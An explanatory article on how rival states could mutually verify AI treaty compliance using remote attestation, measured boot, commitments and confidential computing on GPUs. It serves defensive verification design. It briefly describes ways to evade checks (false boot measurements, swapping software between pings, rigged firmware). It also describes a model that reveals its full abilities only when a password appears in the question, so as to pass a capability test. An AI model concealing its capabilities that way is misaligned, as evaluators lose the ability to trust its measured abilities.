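# Mutual verification of hardware and software stacks for AI compliance checks

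## Two parties, one checking machine

Mutual verification is a process in which two parties who distrust each other check the same computer so that each can trust it for its own purpose. It matters for AI because countries may one day agree to limit what they train and deploy, and each country will want to know that its rivals are complying. Satellite images can show a data centre and its power lines but not what the chips inside are computing, so other computers have to do part of the checking. Those computers need to be checked too, because one side has to trust their results and the other has to trust that they reveal nothing else.

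No agreement with technical verification of AI computations appears to be in force. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

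### A training run under a treaty

Suppose two rival states sign such an agreement. One, the prover, has trained a large AI model and must show that the training run followed the rules. The other, the verifier, must judge whether it did. In practice, each state would probably play both parts. The treaty sets two conditions. The run must use fewer than a set number of arithmetic operations, and the finished model must score below a set mark on a test of how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, discusses conditions of this kind.

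The prover will not hand over the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, so showing them to a rival would give the rival the model. The training data and code are secret too. The verifier also has to keep its test questions secret, because a prover that saw them in advance could train the model to do badly on those questions while keeping the rest of its dangerous knowledge.

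Baker and colleagues observe that, whatever the rule, much of the problem is finding out which models, data and code the prover really used, so that the verifier can have the right tests run on them. The prover's weights and the verifier's questions must therefore be on the same computer, and neither party has a reason to trust the other's. A prover that controlled the computer could read the questions or make the machine print "compliant" whatever the model does, and a verifier that controlled it could copy the weights. Buying the machine from a company in a third country would only add a party that both must trust.

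The verifier mainly fears a false "compliant" result, while the prover mainly fears a leak. To a lesser degree, the prover also fears a false accusation, and the verifier fears that its tests will leak. As one answer, *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a data centre that the two sides build, maintain and secure together, for computations on data that neither of them may see.

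Evidence can come from people as well as computers. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies' work. These could start with comparatively little preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal or good at lying they are. The other three use security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. These technical approaches could provide finer detail, but Baker and colleagues expect that a cheating state could get round them until research has made substantial progress, and many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

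### The layers of the stack

A program never runs on its own. It depends on other programs, which depend on chips, which sit in a building that somebody guards. The stack is the whole of this arrangement. For the machine that tests the prover's model, it looks roughly like this:

| Layer | What it includes | Its part in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Walls, locks, power, cables, staff | Keeps people away from the hardware and limits what can leave the site |
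| Chips | Processors, AI chips, memory, network cards | Carry out the arithmetic and hold the weights while the model runs |
| Firmware | Small programs stored in the devices themselves | Starts and controls the devices before any other software loads |
| Operating system | The system itself and the drivers for each device | Shares out memory and moves data between programs and chips |
| Compilers and libraries | Tools and ready-made code | Turn what the programmers wrote into instructions for the chips |
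| Application | The test program | Loads the model, puts the questions, adds up the score and prints the result |

The trusted computing base for a guarantee is the set of parts whose failure would break that guarantee. If a thief steals a disk that stores the prover's weights in encrypted form, the test may have to stop, but the weights stay secret. The disk is therefore outside the trusted computing base for secrecy, while the chip that decrypts the weights is inside it. The prover and the verifier have different trusted computing bases because they want different guarantees. For example, a mistake in how the test program adds up the score could produce a false "compliant" result without leaking any weights. "Trusted" means that a party has to rely on these parts, whether or not they deserve trust, and designers try to keep them few.

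A party has unilateral trust in a device when it alone has grounds to trust it, usually because it made or bought the device itself. Much of verification needs only unilateral trust. For example, the verifier can do its own calculations on a laptop from a local shop, and the prover need not care what is in the laptop as long as no secrets reach it. Mutual verification is necessary for whatever records which code and weights the prover's data centre actually ran, and for the machine that runs tests on the weights. Commercial cloud computing has tools that seem well suited to this, including remote attestation (a machine's signed report of what it is running) and confidential computing (which shields data even from the machine's operator), but they too depend on the layers of hardware and software beneath them.

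### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Three pieces of cryptography come up in nearly every proposal.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 64 characters, which begin 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. Two parties can therefore compare 64 characters to check whether their copies of a terabyte of weights differ, even by one bit.

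A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key. In a small example of RSA, one of the older schemes, the signer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign the message "4", she raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it with the published numbers by cubing 16, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33, which leaves the original message, 4, as the remainder. With numbers this small, anybody could work out the secret 7. Real keys replace the 33 with a number of 600 digits or more, for which no practical way to work out the secret is publicly known, and the signer normally signs a padded hash of the message instead of the message itself. A valid signature is good evidence that the holder of the key signed the statement, but it doesn't show that the statement is true.

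A cryptographic commitment is a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Suppose the prover wants to commit today to a "yes" or "no" answer about whether a run went over some limit, and disclose the answer in a year. The prover joins the answer to a long random number, hashes the two together and gives the verifier the result. Because the verifier cannot guess the random number, it cannot find the answer by hashing both words and seeing which one matches. The prover cannot change its answer later, because it would have to find a second random number that gives the other answer the same hash.

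In the training-run case, the prover commits to its weights and later loads them and the random number into the checking machine, which recomputes the hash and compares it with the commitment. If they match, the tests run on the model to which the prover committed. But the prover could commit to a harmless model and keep a dangerous one on other hardware. For this reason, Harack and colleagues want the commitments to come from the hardware that runs the computation, or from special devices in its network, and they assume that both sides inspect all this hardware and then monitor it continuously.

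### Transparency against security

A state must open itself to some inspection and monitoring to show that it complies, and it may believe that this openness makes it less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency–security trade-off and see it as the central political difficulty for some of the agreements they examine. After the September 2026 summit, President Trump said that the United States was well ahead of China in AI and added, "I'm not looking to open it up," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was speaking of sharing with China in general, but inspectors would meet the same reluctance.

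States have sometimes accepted treaties they could not verify. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought it unlikely that secret violations would seriously threaten them. For chemical weapons, they spent decades solving the verification problem before they agreed to a treaty. Harack and colleagues, who make this comparison, expect that states may want strong assurance about AI because its strategic value could be so high. If that is right, AI is more like chemical weapons, and a treaty will have to wait for verification that both sides can accept.

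A checking machine could ease the trade-off by giving the verifier only a result, "compliant" or "violation", and not the data behind it. That result carries one bit of information, while the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at eight bits each, come to eight trillion bits. Harack and colleagues describe an ideal they call verifiable confidential computing, in which a party keeps its data perfectly private and can still show that every one of its computations followed the rules. They accept that real systems will only approximate it.

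Even a one-bit result can reveal sensitive information if the verifier chooses the test. For example, a supposed safety test might actually check whether the prover's training data contains a particular intelligence report. The prover therefore needs some assurance about what a test does when it isn't allowed to read the code. Harack and colleagues recommend open research on "meta-evaluations", techniques for showing that secret test code does what its owner declares, though they acknowledge that these may never be perfect. Checking the machine itself also involves a trade-off between assurance and secrecy, because the more closely the two sides examine its chips, the more they learn about designs that chip companies guard carefully.

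### How much checking is enough

The answer depends on the kind of cheat the verifier expects. Cryptographers had long worked with two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, and a malicious party will do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell added a third kind between these two, the covert adversary, which will cheat only if it expects to escape detection. A protocol secure against such an adversary can leave cheating possible, as long as the honest party catches an attempt with at least a stated probability, which Aumann and Lindell call the deterrence factor.

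The probability of detection needed to deter cheating depends on what a state stands to gain and lose. Let G be the value of a successful violation to the state, L its loss if exposed, and p the probability of detection. On average, the state gains (1 − p)G and loses pL by cheating, so it expects a net loss once p exceeds G/(G + L). If the gain and loss are equal, p must exceed 50%. If a secret model would be worth nineteen times the penalty, p must exceed 95%. A state that expects AI to decide the balance of power might value a violation so highly that no realistic chance of detection would deter it, so Baker and colleagues ask for methods that work even against states determined to conceal what they are doing.

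The covert adversary model fits the prover's risk less well. If the prover catches the verifier copying the weights, the verifier faces a penalty but still has the weights. A machine that prevents the leak is therefore worth much more to the prover than one that only detects it afterward.

For violations of the rules, at any rate, the verifier can reach a high chance of detection without checking everything. Let the prover divide its training run into many segments and commit to the contents of each. Only then does the verifier pick segments at random for the machine to recompute and check; if it picked them earlier, the prover could tidy up the chosen ones. When a fraction f of the segments breaks the rules, one random pick lands on a clean segment with probability 1 − f, and n independent picks all land on clean segments with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of hitting at least one bad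 segment is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of segments violate a rule, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one violation. This chance depends on the violation rate and the number of checks, so it is about the same for a run of ten million segments as for a run of a hundred thousand. At a violation rate of 0.1%, 300 checks succeed only about 26% of the time, and the verifier would need roughly 3,000 to get back to 95%. If only one segment in a million is bad, 300 checks would almost never find a violation. Sampling therefore suits rules that a cheat must break on a large scale to gain anything, such as a limit on the size of a training run.

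The formula also covers only what is on the prover's list, so a run in a hidden data centre is never sampled. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task with its own methods.

The formula also assumes that every check of a bad segment exposes it. If a check recognises a bad segment only half the time, f in the formula becomes f/2, and the chance that 300 checks detect a violation at a 1% violation rate falls from 95% to about 78%. More checks can make up for that, but if the prover has altered the machine to pass every segment, the chance of detection is zero for any n.

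## Remote attestation

The verifier therefore needs to know remotely that the checking machine is running the agreed program and not one altered to pass everything. The usual tool is remote attestation, in which the machine signs a report of what it is running. Companies already use it to decide whether to trust computers they don't control. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a device maker that keeps an AI model encrypted on its customers' devices and sends the key only to devices that pass attestation. A prover could protect its weights similarly, by releasing the key only after the report shows that the machine has loaded the agreed test program.

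### From the factory key to the finished report

The process starts in the factory, where each chip gets its own secret key. If the manufacturer generates the key elsewhere and copies it onto the chip, it has to protect the key in transit. Alternatively, the chip can generate the key itself, so that the secret part never leaves the chip. Birkholz and colleagues warn that even then the factory must keep track of which public key came from which chip. Otherwise an attacker could insert their own key, have the manufacturer vouch for it, and sign false reports on any computer.

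The next step, measured boot, happens every time the machine starts. A computer starts in stages: a small program fixed in the hardware loads a larger one, which loads a larger one still. Before each stage hands over control, it hashes the next stage. This hash, the measurement, goes into a special register that software cannot overwrite. Software can only extend the register, which means replacing its value according to the formula

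new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

where H is a hash function and ‖ means that the two strings are joined end to end. The register goes back to zero only when the machine restarts.

Real register values are at least 64 characters long, but a toy version with two-digit numbers works the same way. The toy hash function writes the old value and the measurement side by side as a four-digit number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder. The machine loads a bootloader (the program that starts the operating system), then the operating system, then the test program. Their measurements are 41, 27 and 68. In the right-hand column, the prover has changed one line of the operating system, so its measurement is 28.

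| Stage | Register with the agreed software | Register with the altered operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 00 | 00 |
| Bootloader | 0041 ÷ 97 leaves 41 | 0041 ÷ 97 leaves 41 |
| Operating system | 4127 ÷ 97 leaves 53 | 4128 ÷ 97 leaves 54 |
| Test program | 5368 ÷ 97 leaves 33 | 5468 ÷ 97 leaves 36 |

The final value is 36 instead of 33, although the bootloader and the test program are the same as before. The loading order also affects the final value. If the machine loaded the agreed test program before the agreed operating system, the register would end at 18.

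The altered operating system cannot erase its own measurement, because the bootloader recorded it before the operating system ran. But it can record a false measurement for whatever comes next. In the toy version, it can cheat by entering 65 for the test program instead of 68, which brings the register to 33 again. With a real hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find such a number.

In many PCs and servers, the register sits in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM relies on another component to collect and supply measurements, so the first code to run has to do this correctly. Measured boot doesn't stop anything from running, but a related feature, secure boot, blocks system software that lacks an approved signature.

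The attestation appraiser, which checks the evidence, now sends the machine a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip signs the register value and the nonce together, and this signed statement is the core of the report. Without the nonce, the prover could run the agreed software on Monday, save the report, and resend it on Tuesday while running something else.

To check the signature, the appraiser needs to know that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It learns this from certificates, which are signed statements that a certain public key belongs to a certain holder. The manufacturer uses a root key to sign certificates for a few lower-level keys, then uses those keys to sign certificates for the keys in individual chips. The appraiser follows this chain from the chip up to the root key, whose public half it already has.

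Finally, the appraiser compares the measurements with reference values, which are measurements of software known to be acceptable. In the toy case, it expects 33 and rejects 36. The machine usually also sends its individual measurements, so the appraiser can repeat the calculation and find the stage that differs.

### Who does what

RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.) is the Internet Engineering Task Force's general description of remote attestation. Engineers at Microsoft, Intel, Huawei and elsewhere wrote it, so engineers from American and Chinese companies already share a vocabulary for remote attestation. It defines roles without specifying who must fill them. The last column below applies the main roles to two rival states.

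| Role | Task | Usual holder in business | Possible holder between rival states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | A rented server | The prover's data centre, or a checking machine that both sides use |
| Appraiser (RFC 9334 calls it "Verifier") | Checks the evidence and issues a result | The customer or a specialist service | One appraiser for each state, on hardware that state trusts |
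| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | A customer about to upload data | The verifier, before it believes a test result; the prover, before it loads its weights |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce reliable evidence | The chip manufacturer | The manufacturer, or a body that the two states set up |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the acceptable measurements | The manufacturer and the software's publisher | The two states together |

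The appraiser is the easiest part because it needs only public keys, reference values and a little arithmetic. Each state can run its own copy, so unilateral trust is enough. Two correct appraisers with the same inputs and policy will reach the same result, so the states are more likely to disagree about the inputs, and especially about the endorser.

They may also disagree about who sees the evidence. A report can reveal that a machine runs an old version of its firmware with a known weakness, which would help an attacker choose a target. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the attester can ask the appraiser to provide evidence about its own system first. But whichever party goes first must consider its evidence safe to show to a party it hasn't yet verified. This should be a minor problem for a checking machine whose software both states have already read, but it is a bigger one for the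 prover's main data centres.

### Attesting a GPU with its host

Most AI computation happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have their own processors, memory and firmware. A report on the host, the ordinary processor that controls the GPUs, does not cover these components. NVIDIA released the first commercial system that also attests GPUs, starting with its H100 chip. The company has published only outlines of how the system works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues pieced together the details from patents, driver code and their own experiments in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). They used a server with AMD processors and tested one GPU at a time, because their platform did not support using the system with several at once.

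NVIDIA's system requires a confidential virtual machine, which the processor isolates from the host's operating system. The software that checks the GPU runs inside this virtual machine, so a remote party must verify the virtual machine before it can trust that software's conclusions about the GPU.

On an Intel processor, the virtual machine obtains a report on itself and passes it to a small Intel program outside the virtual machine, which signs it. The remote party then checks the signature against Intel's certificates, as *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes. AMD has its own equivalent.

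NVIDIA burns a device identity key into fuses on the GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines a secret stored in its fuses with measurements of some of its firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key. Changing that firmware therefore changes the attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

The appraising software collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from NVIDIA's driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It then uses an NVIDIA online service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

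If the chain is valid, the software next checks the GPU's report, which contains the appraiser's nonce and 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. The report also lists the driver and firmware versions, which the software uses to download the matching reference values from another NVIDIA service. The software checks NVIDIA's signature on the reference values and compares them with the records in the report. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to "ready" and begin work.

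Schambach and colleagues combined the two procedures in one system. Some of them work for Scontain, which makes part of the software they used. A separate service receives the reports on the virtual machine and the GPU. A module in the virtual machine's operating system then hashes the AI application, and the service releases the decryption keys only if this hash also matches the user's policy. A prover could withhold the key to its weights in the same way.

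NVIDIA supplies the GPU's identity, the root certificate, the revocation responses and the reference values. Intel or AMD does much the same for the host. The party seeking assurance contributes a nonce, its saved copies of the manufacturers' root certificates and the decision to proceed. It must also accept much about the GPU's internals without verification. Gu and colleagues found that an NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents name different processors within the GPU as the one that performs attestation. They argue that this does not affect security as long as both processors are trustworthy, but a rival state would probably want to know which one is used.

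A large training run uses thousands of GPUs, and each needs its own report. Birkholz and colleagues call such a system a composite device and give the example of a large router, in which one module collects evidence from all the others and passes it on. The verifier must also check that the list of modules is complete, because a prover could connect unmonitored chips to a cluster of attested ones and use them for work that leaves no record. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest that the chips could check each other's certificates before exchanging data, or that the controlling processor could include every chip's identity in its report.

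Intel, AMD and NVIDIA also use different report formats. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation took over governance of TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open specification for a common record format, as Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported. A TRACE record links a machine's attestation to the software that an AI agent ran there, the policies that applied, the types of data involved and the tools the agent used. The specification takes its roles from RFC 9334. TRACE comes from OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, with support from AMD, Intel and Microsoft, among others. OPAQUE's chief executive says that with TRACE "we can control what they're allowed to do and prove what they actually did". This is a vendor's claim, and a record is only as reliable as the underlying attestation and the software that fills it in. Developers downloaded TRACE's reference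 library nearly 135,000 times in its first ten weeks, though such counts usually include automated downloads. A common format would make it easier for two states to appraise American and Chinese chips with the same tools, but they would still have to decide whose signatures to accept.

### What a valid report proves

A valid signature, the correct nonce and a match on every measurement show that a particular chip loaded particular code at some time before it signed the report. This assumes that the chip's key is still secret (attackers with physical access have extracted such keys) and that the hardware works as its manufacturer describes. The result is useful, but it leaves three gaps even if both assumptions hold.

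#### Which code, but not whether it is good

A measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program works correctly. If the test program adds up the score wrongly, its measurement will still match the reference value. The two sides therefore have to read the source code in advance, and they need a way to show that the measured program was built from that code. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) similarly argues that regulators need evidence of what an AI agent can do as well as proof that it runs on verified hardware.

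A measurement of the test program doesn't identify the model under test either. To identify the model, the program has to hash the weights and include the hash in the signed report so that the verifier can compare it with the prover's earlier commitment. Baker and colleagues propose extending this to whole training runs. The prover's chips would sign "workload certificates" confirming that a model came from particular code and data.

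Such a certificate is hard to produce because the monitoring software has to recognise which numbers in memory are the weights, and a prover might disguise a forbidden model as the output of a harmless program. The prover could also delete an incriminating certificate and hand over only the rest. To expose this, Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip keep a secure count of the certificates it has issued. The verifier could then ask for the count, signed together with a fresh nonce, and check whether any certificates are missing.

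#### What was loaded, but not what is running now

The nonce proves that the signature is recent, but the measurements may date from startup, weeks earlier. Between reports, the prover might also have restarted the machine with different software and then restarted it with the agreed version.

A partial answer is to ask often and at unpredictable times. Baker and colleagues propose randomly timed queries that the machine must answer quickly, so that the prover has no time to swap the agreed software back in. If these pings arrive at random, once every T minutes on average, the chance that none arrives during a violation lasting w minutes is

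P = e^(−w/T)

where e is about 2.718. With one ping every ten minutes on average, a violation that lasts an hour has a 0.25% chance of escaping them all. A five-minute violation has a 61% chance, but it isn't worth much to someone who wants to train a large model, especially as each swap also costs two restarts. A hundred separate five-minute violations would have practically no chance of escaping every ping. Pings at regular ten-minute intervals would be much weaker, since the prover would always know how long it had until the next one.

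Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to also cover the time between pings. At startup, the verifier could give the machine an encrypted password, which the machine would keep only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If the machine could later return the password, the verifier would know it had not restarted. Future chips could count the clock cycles they run without approved firmware. Electricity meters outside the chips could roughly check whether the chips had run continuously.

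Fast pings need a connection to the machine, but the prover may have cut it off from outside networks to protect secrets. A pinging device inside the building might solve this problem if both sides trusted it.

None of these measures would reveal an attacker who exploits a bug to take control of the approved software while it is running. The machine doesn't restart, the register keeps its old value and the chip keeps giving correct responses. Pings are good evidence that nobody has swapped the software, but they depend on that software being hard to break into.

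#### This machine, but not any other

A report covers only the chip that signs it, so inspectors could receive perfect reports from every declared data centre and still know nothing about a hidden one. To find hidden chips, they would need other methods, such as tracking random samples of chips from factory to destruction, an option Baker and colleagues list.

Baker and colleagues also describe a way to make hidden chips useless. AI chips could slow themselves down unless they regularly received a signed confirmation from the verifier, which would send it only after seeing acceptable workload certificates. A chip in a secret data centre would receive no confirmations, so it would slow down. But the prover would possess the chips and have a strong incentive to disable this mechanism, and making chips tamper-proof is still a major technical problem. The mechanism would not affect existing chips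 that lack it. It would also give the verifier the power to switch off a rival's AI industry, so Baker and colleagues offer a milder version in which the prover's own chips issue the confirmations and the verifier only sees them.

### The manufacturer as sole guarantor

A company that rents NVIDIA chips probably trusts NVIDIA already, and it mainly wants protection from the cloud provider. A state has more reason to distrust the manufacturer, which may answer to a rival state.

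A dishonest manufacturer could abuse the system in several ways. It could issue a certificate for a key that it holds itself and then sign reports for a machine that doesn't exist. It could sign firmware with a hidden function and add the firmware's measurement to its list of reference values. It could also revoke the certificates of a rival's chips so that they failed every check. An appraiser following the normal procedure would not detect the first two abuses, and would blame the chips for the third. The manufacturer's government might also force it to do any of these things.

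If China checked an American model on NVIDIA chips, it would have to consider that NVIDIA might have helped fake the "compliant" result. If the United States checked a Chinese model on the same chips, China would worry that NVIDIA's firmware was copying the weights. With Huawei chips, the United States would have both worries. According to Baker and colleagues, Huawei is one of several chip designers besides NVIDIA that have built or announced some form of confidential computing. Each side could therefore offer a system with its own company as the root of trust, but neither would have much reason to accept the other's.

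Some checks do not need the manufacturer's keys. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how long different parts of a GPU take to reach its memory. Small differences between chips produce a pattern that can serve as a fingerprint. On one GPU under full load for six hours, the timings typically varied by only 0.09 of a clock cycle. Their method told two GPUs apart every time, but these were different products. For chips of the same model, they rely on earlier research.

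Alpay and Alpay also estimated where a GPU was from how quickly it answered messages. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 0.79 milliseconds after the message was sent must come from within about 79 kilometres. A dishonest prover can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than light allows. With measurements from 168 points around the world, they placed one GPU within 44 kilometres of the data centre where it was supposed to be. An inspector who had recorded the fingerprints of declared chips could therefore check periodically that they were still in place, if the prover cooperated. But the fingerprint does not show what firmware a chip is running, so it cannot replace the signed report.

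Other proposals keep the signed report but remove some of the manufacturer's authority over which devices are trusted. Birkholz and colleagues observe that the owner of a set of devices can endorse them itself or give the appraiser a list of their individual keys. Two states could do something similar by inspecting a batch of chips together, recording each chip's public key and accepting reports only from those chips. The manufacturer could then no longer vouch for a nonexistent machine or exclude a real one, though it could still sign bad firmware.

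Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to revoke the manufacturer's signing key and have a verifier chosen by the states approve firmware instead. If that verifier is the rival state, it could approve firmware that steals the prover's weights. Requiring a signature from each state would avoid this, but it would also let either one block an urgent security update. Baker and colleagues mention proposals to require similar multi-party approval before anyone can use a chip's built-in locks to enforce a rule.

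The states would also need reference values that do not come from the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover and verifier could produce them together by simulating a compliant startup inside a confidential computing system, so that the verifier learns the correct measurements without seeing the prover's private code. This is somewhat circular, since both sides must already trust the system that runs the simulation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a new mechanism for AI chips that would act as a trusted third party between states. Its design would be fully open source so that every party could audit it.

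New keys leave the chip's hardware unchanged. The first code a chip runs is usually stored in permanent memory, and no earlier stage exists to measure it. Baker and colleagues note that malicious firmware at this level might hide itself from attestation. The manufacturer could also have kept copies of the chips' secret keys, or the openly designed security module could be a decoy that does not control the rest of the chip. In each case the signatures would be valid and the measurements would match, so a state that wants to rule out these possibilities has to examine the chips themselves.

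## Confidential computing

Even if the chips are sound and the report is genuine, the prover has another reason to withhold its weights, because the checking machine has to decrypt them to run the model. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system could then copy them from memory. The verifier's test questions could be copied the same way. Confidential computing tries to prevent this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operator's software. The technique comes from cloud computing, where customers want to rent a machine without trusting its owner. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists two large projects to bring it to AI services, one by Microsoft and OpenAI and one by Amazon and Anthropic.

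### What the hardware isolates, and from whom

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The hypervisor, the program that manages them, can normally read all their memory. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the processor generates a fresh key for it, and a circuit on the chip encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to memory and decrypts what it reads back. The key stays inside the processor and disappears when the virtual machine stops. The hypervisor, the server's administrators and its other customers can therefore read the virtual machine's memory only in encrypted form.

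GPUs complicate this arrangement because they have to compute on the data and so need them in readable form. A disk or network card only stores or carries data, so the virtual machine can encrypt them first. Gu and colleagues traced how NVIDIA's H100 handles this. When the GPU starts, its control processor and the driver in the virtual machine agree on a shared secret, from which they derive the keys that protect commands and data. Encrypted data then pass through ordinary memory, where the hypervisor can read but not decipher them, and the GPU decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. GPUs that share a model also exchange intermediate results, over links that NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation encrypts.

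While the H100 is running, the model weights are unencrypted in its memory. They are protected physically, because the memory and processor share a sealed package that an attacker would have to open without destroying. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks, but a state with the machine in its own building might attempt them.

A TEE also does not protect against the software inside it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, give the example of a virtual machine that accepts remote logins. An administrator could log in after the machine has signed its report and change the code. The software therefore must not support remote login, a keyboard or a screen, and must be able to send out only the agreed result. A flaw in this software would also expose the GPU, because the virtual machine fully controls the GPU. Gu and colleagues list flaws that researchers have found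 in both Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines and that need prompt firmware updates.

Finally, whoever hosts the machine can switch it off. Confidential computing is meant to keep data secret and results correct, but it cannot guarantee that a test will finish, so a treaty would need a rule for tests that the host interrupts.

### Releasing the keys

Each party sends its data to the machine in encrypted form and sends the decryption key only after checking the machine's report. A valid report alone isn't enough, because a dishonest host could own two machines, one running the agreed software and one rigged, and present the first machine's report as the second's. The other party would then send its key to the rigged machine.

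To prevent this, the TEE generates a new key pair when it starts and includes the public key in its signed report. The other party encrypts its own decryption key with this public key before sending it, so only the TEE that produced the report can read the message.

*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard for such exchanges from OPAQUE, the company behind the TRACE format for attestation records. A program that needs the weights requests a random challenge from a key broker, a service acting for the weights' owner. The processor (and the GPU, if the owner requires it) then produces evidence that ties together the challenge, the program's measurement and its public key. The broker makes the usual attestation checks and, if everything matches, encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only that program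 can read it.

OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration uses made-up evidence and skips the GPU's signatures, so the 91 checks in its test suite cover only the protocol's logic. As Pogorelec notes, the exchange also depends on the chip's key staying secret.

### The test from start to finish

In the opening case, the prover has to show that its model scores below a set mark on the verifier's secret questions about weapons of mass destruction. With confidential computing, the test could run like this:

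1. The two sides review the test program, record its measurement and agree on what may leave the machine. Here it is a single word, "compliant" or "violation".
2. The prover encrypts its weights and the verifier encrypts its questions, each with its own key. They load the encrypted files onto the machine.
3. The machine starts the program in a TEE and sends each side a signed report, which each side checks with its own appraiser.
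4. If both are satisfied, each releases its key to the attested program.
5. The program decrypts the files, checks that the weights match the prover's earlier commitment, puts the questions to the model and marks the answers.
6. The program sends both sides the verdict, erases its data and shuts down.

Both parties learn the verdict. The verifier also learns the size of the weights file and roughly how long the test took, and the prover learns the size of the question file. Neither sees the model's answers, which would reveal some of the questions to the prover and some of the model's knowledge to the verifier.

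The agreed output also limits how much a dishonest test program could leak through it. If the two sides agree to release a score between 0.0% and 100.0% instead of a verdict, there are 1,001 possible scores, so each test can reveal at most log₂(1,001) bits, or about ten. Leaking the eight trillion bits of a trillion-parameter model would then take about 800 billion tests. But data can also escape by other routes. Harack and colleagues cite research showing that someone who measures a GPU's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data even when confidential computing is on.

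The parties may want to hide some of their code as well as their data. The code that runs the model can reveal how the prover built it, and the verifier may not want to show how it marks the answers. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code. The TEE then guarantees that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out of the machine.

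This limits leaks but doesn't stop the prover from cheating on the test. Its hidden code could use permitted arithmetic to make the model answer badly. Harack and colleagues describe a similar trick, in which a model shows its full abilities only when the question contains a password. As a partial remedy, they suggest training small models on known data with the prover's secret training algorithm. If the algorithm works much better in these trials than the large model's performance would suggest, the large model may have concealed abilities.

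### Who watches the watchers?

Even with limited output, a secret test could be designed to look for something else, such as a particular intelligence report. Harack and colleagues also imagine a verifier that wants to find out whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, which could expose a weakness in the prover's forces. The prover could demand a check on the verifier's test, but that check would itself need checking, and so on without end. Harack and colleagues compare this problem to the old political question "Who watches the watchers?" and offer five ideas for addressing it, though they don't claim to have solved it.

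One option is to let people from neutral states read the questions that the prover may not see. Harack and colleagues suggest elsewhere that human assessors could work inside a guarded facility and send out a single bit per judgement. Because the two sides cannot erase a person's memory as they can a computer's, assessors in the most sensitive cases might have to live and work at an isolated site for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

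The other ideas rely mainly on software. The two sides could develop public meta-evaluations, such as a program that flags questions unrelated to weapons of mass destruction. The verifier could study such a program and disguise its questions to get past it, but this would take effort. Several states could also develop private checking programs and compare their results. If the programs disagreed about a test, the states would examine that test more closely.

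Alternatively, the verifier could declare exactly what its test measures, and the machine could replace a random part of the test with public questions on the same subject. A large change in the result would suggest that the declaration was false. Finally, the verifier could commit to its questions before it knows which checks they will face. If it had secretly included other questions, it would have to risk exposure or refuse a check that everyone could see was harmless. However, each check would work only once, because the verifier could design its next test to pass it.

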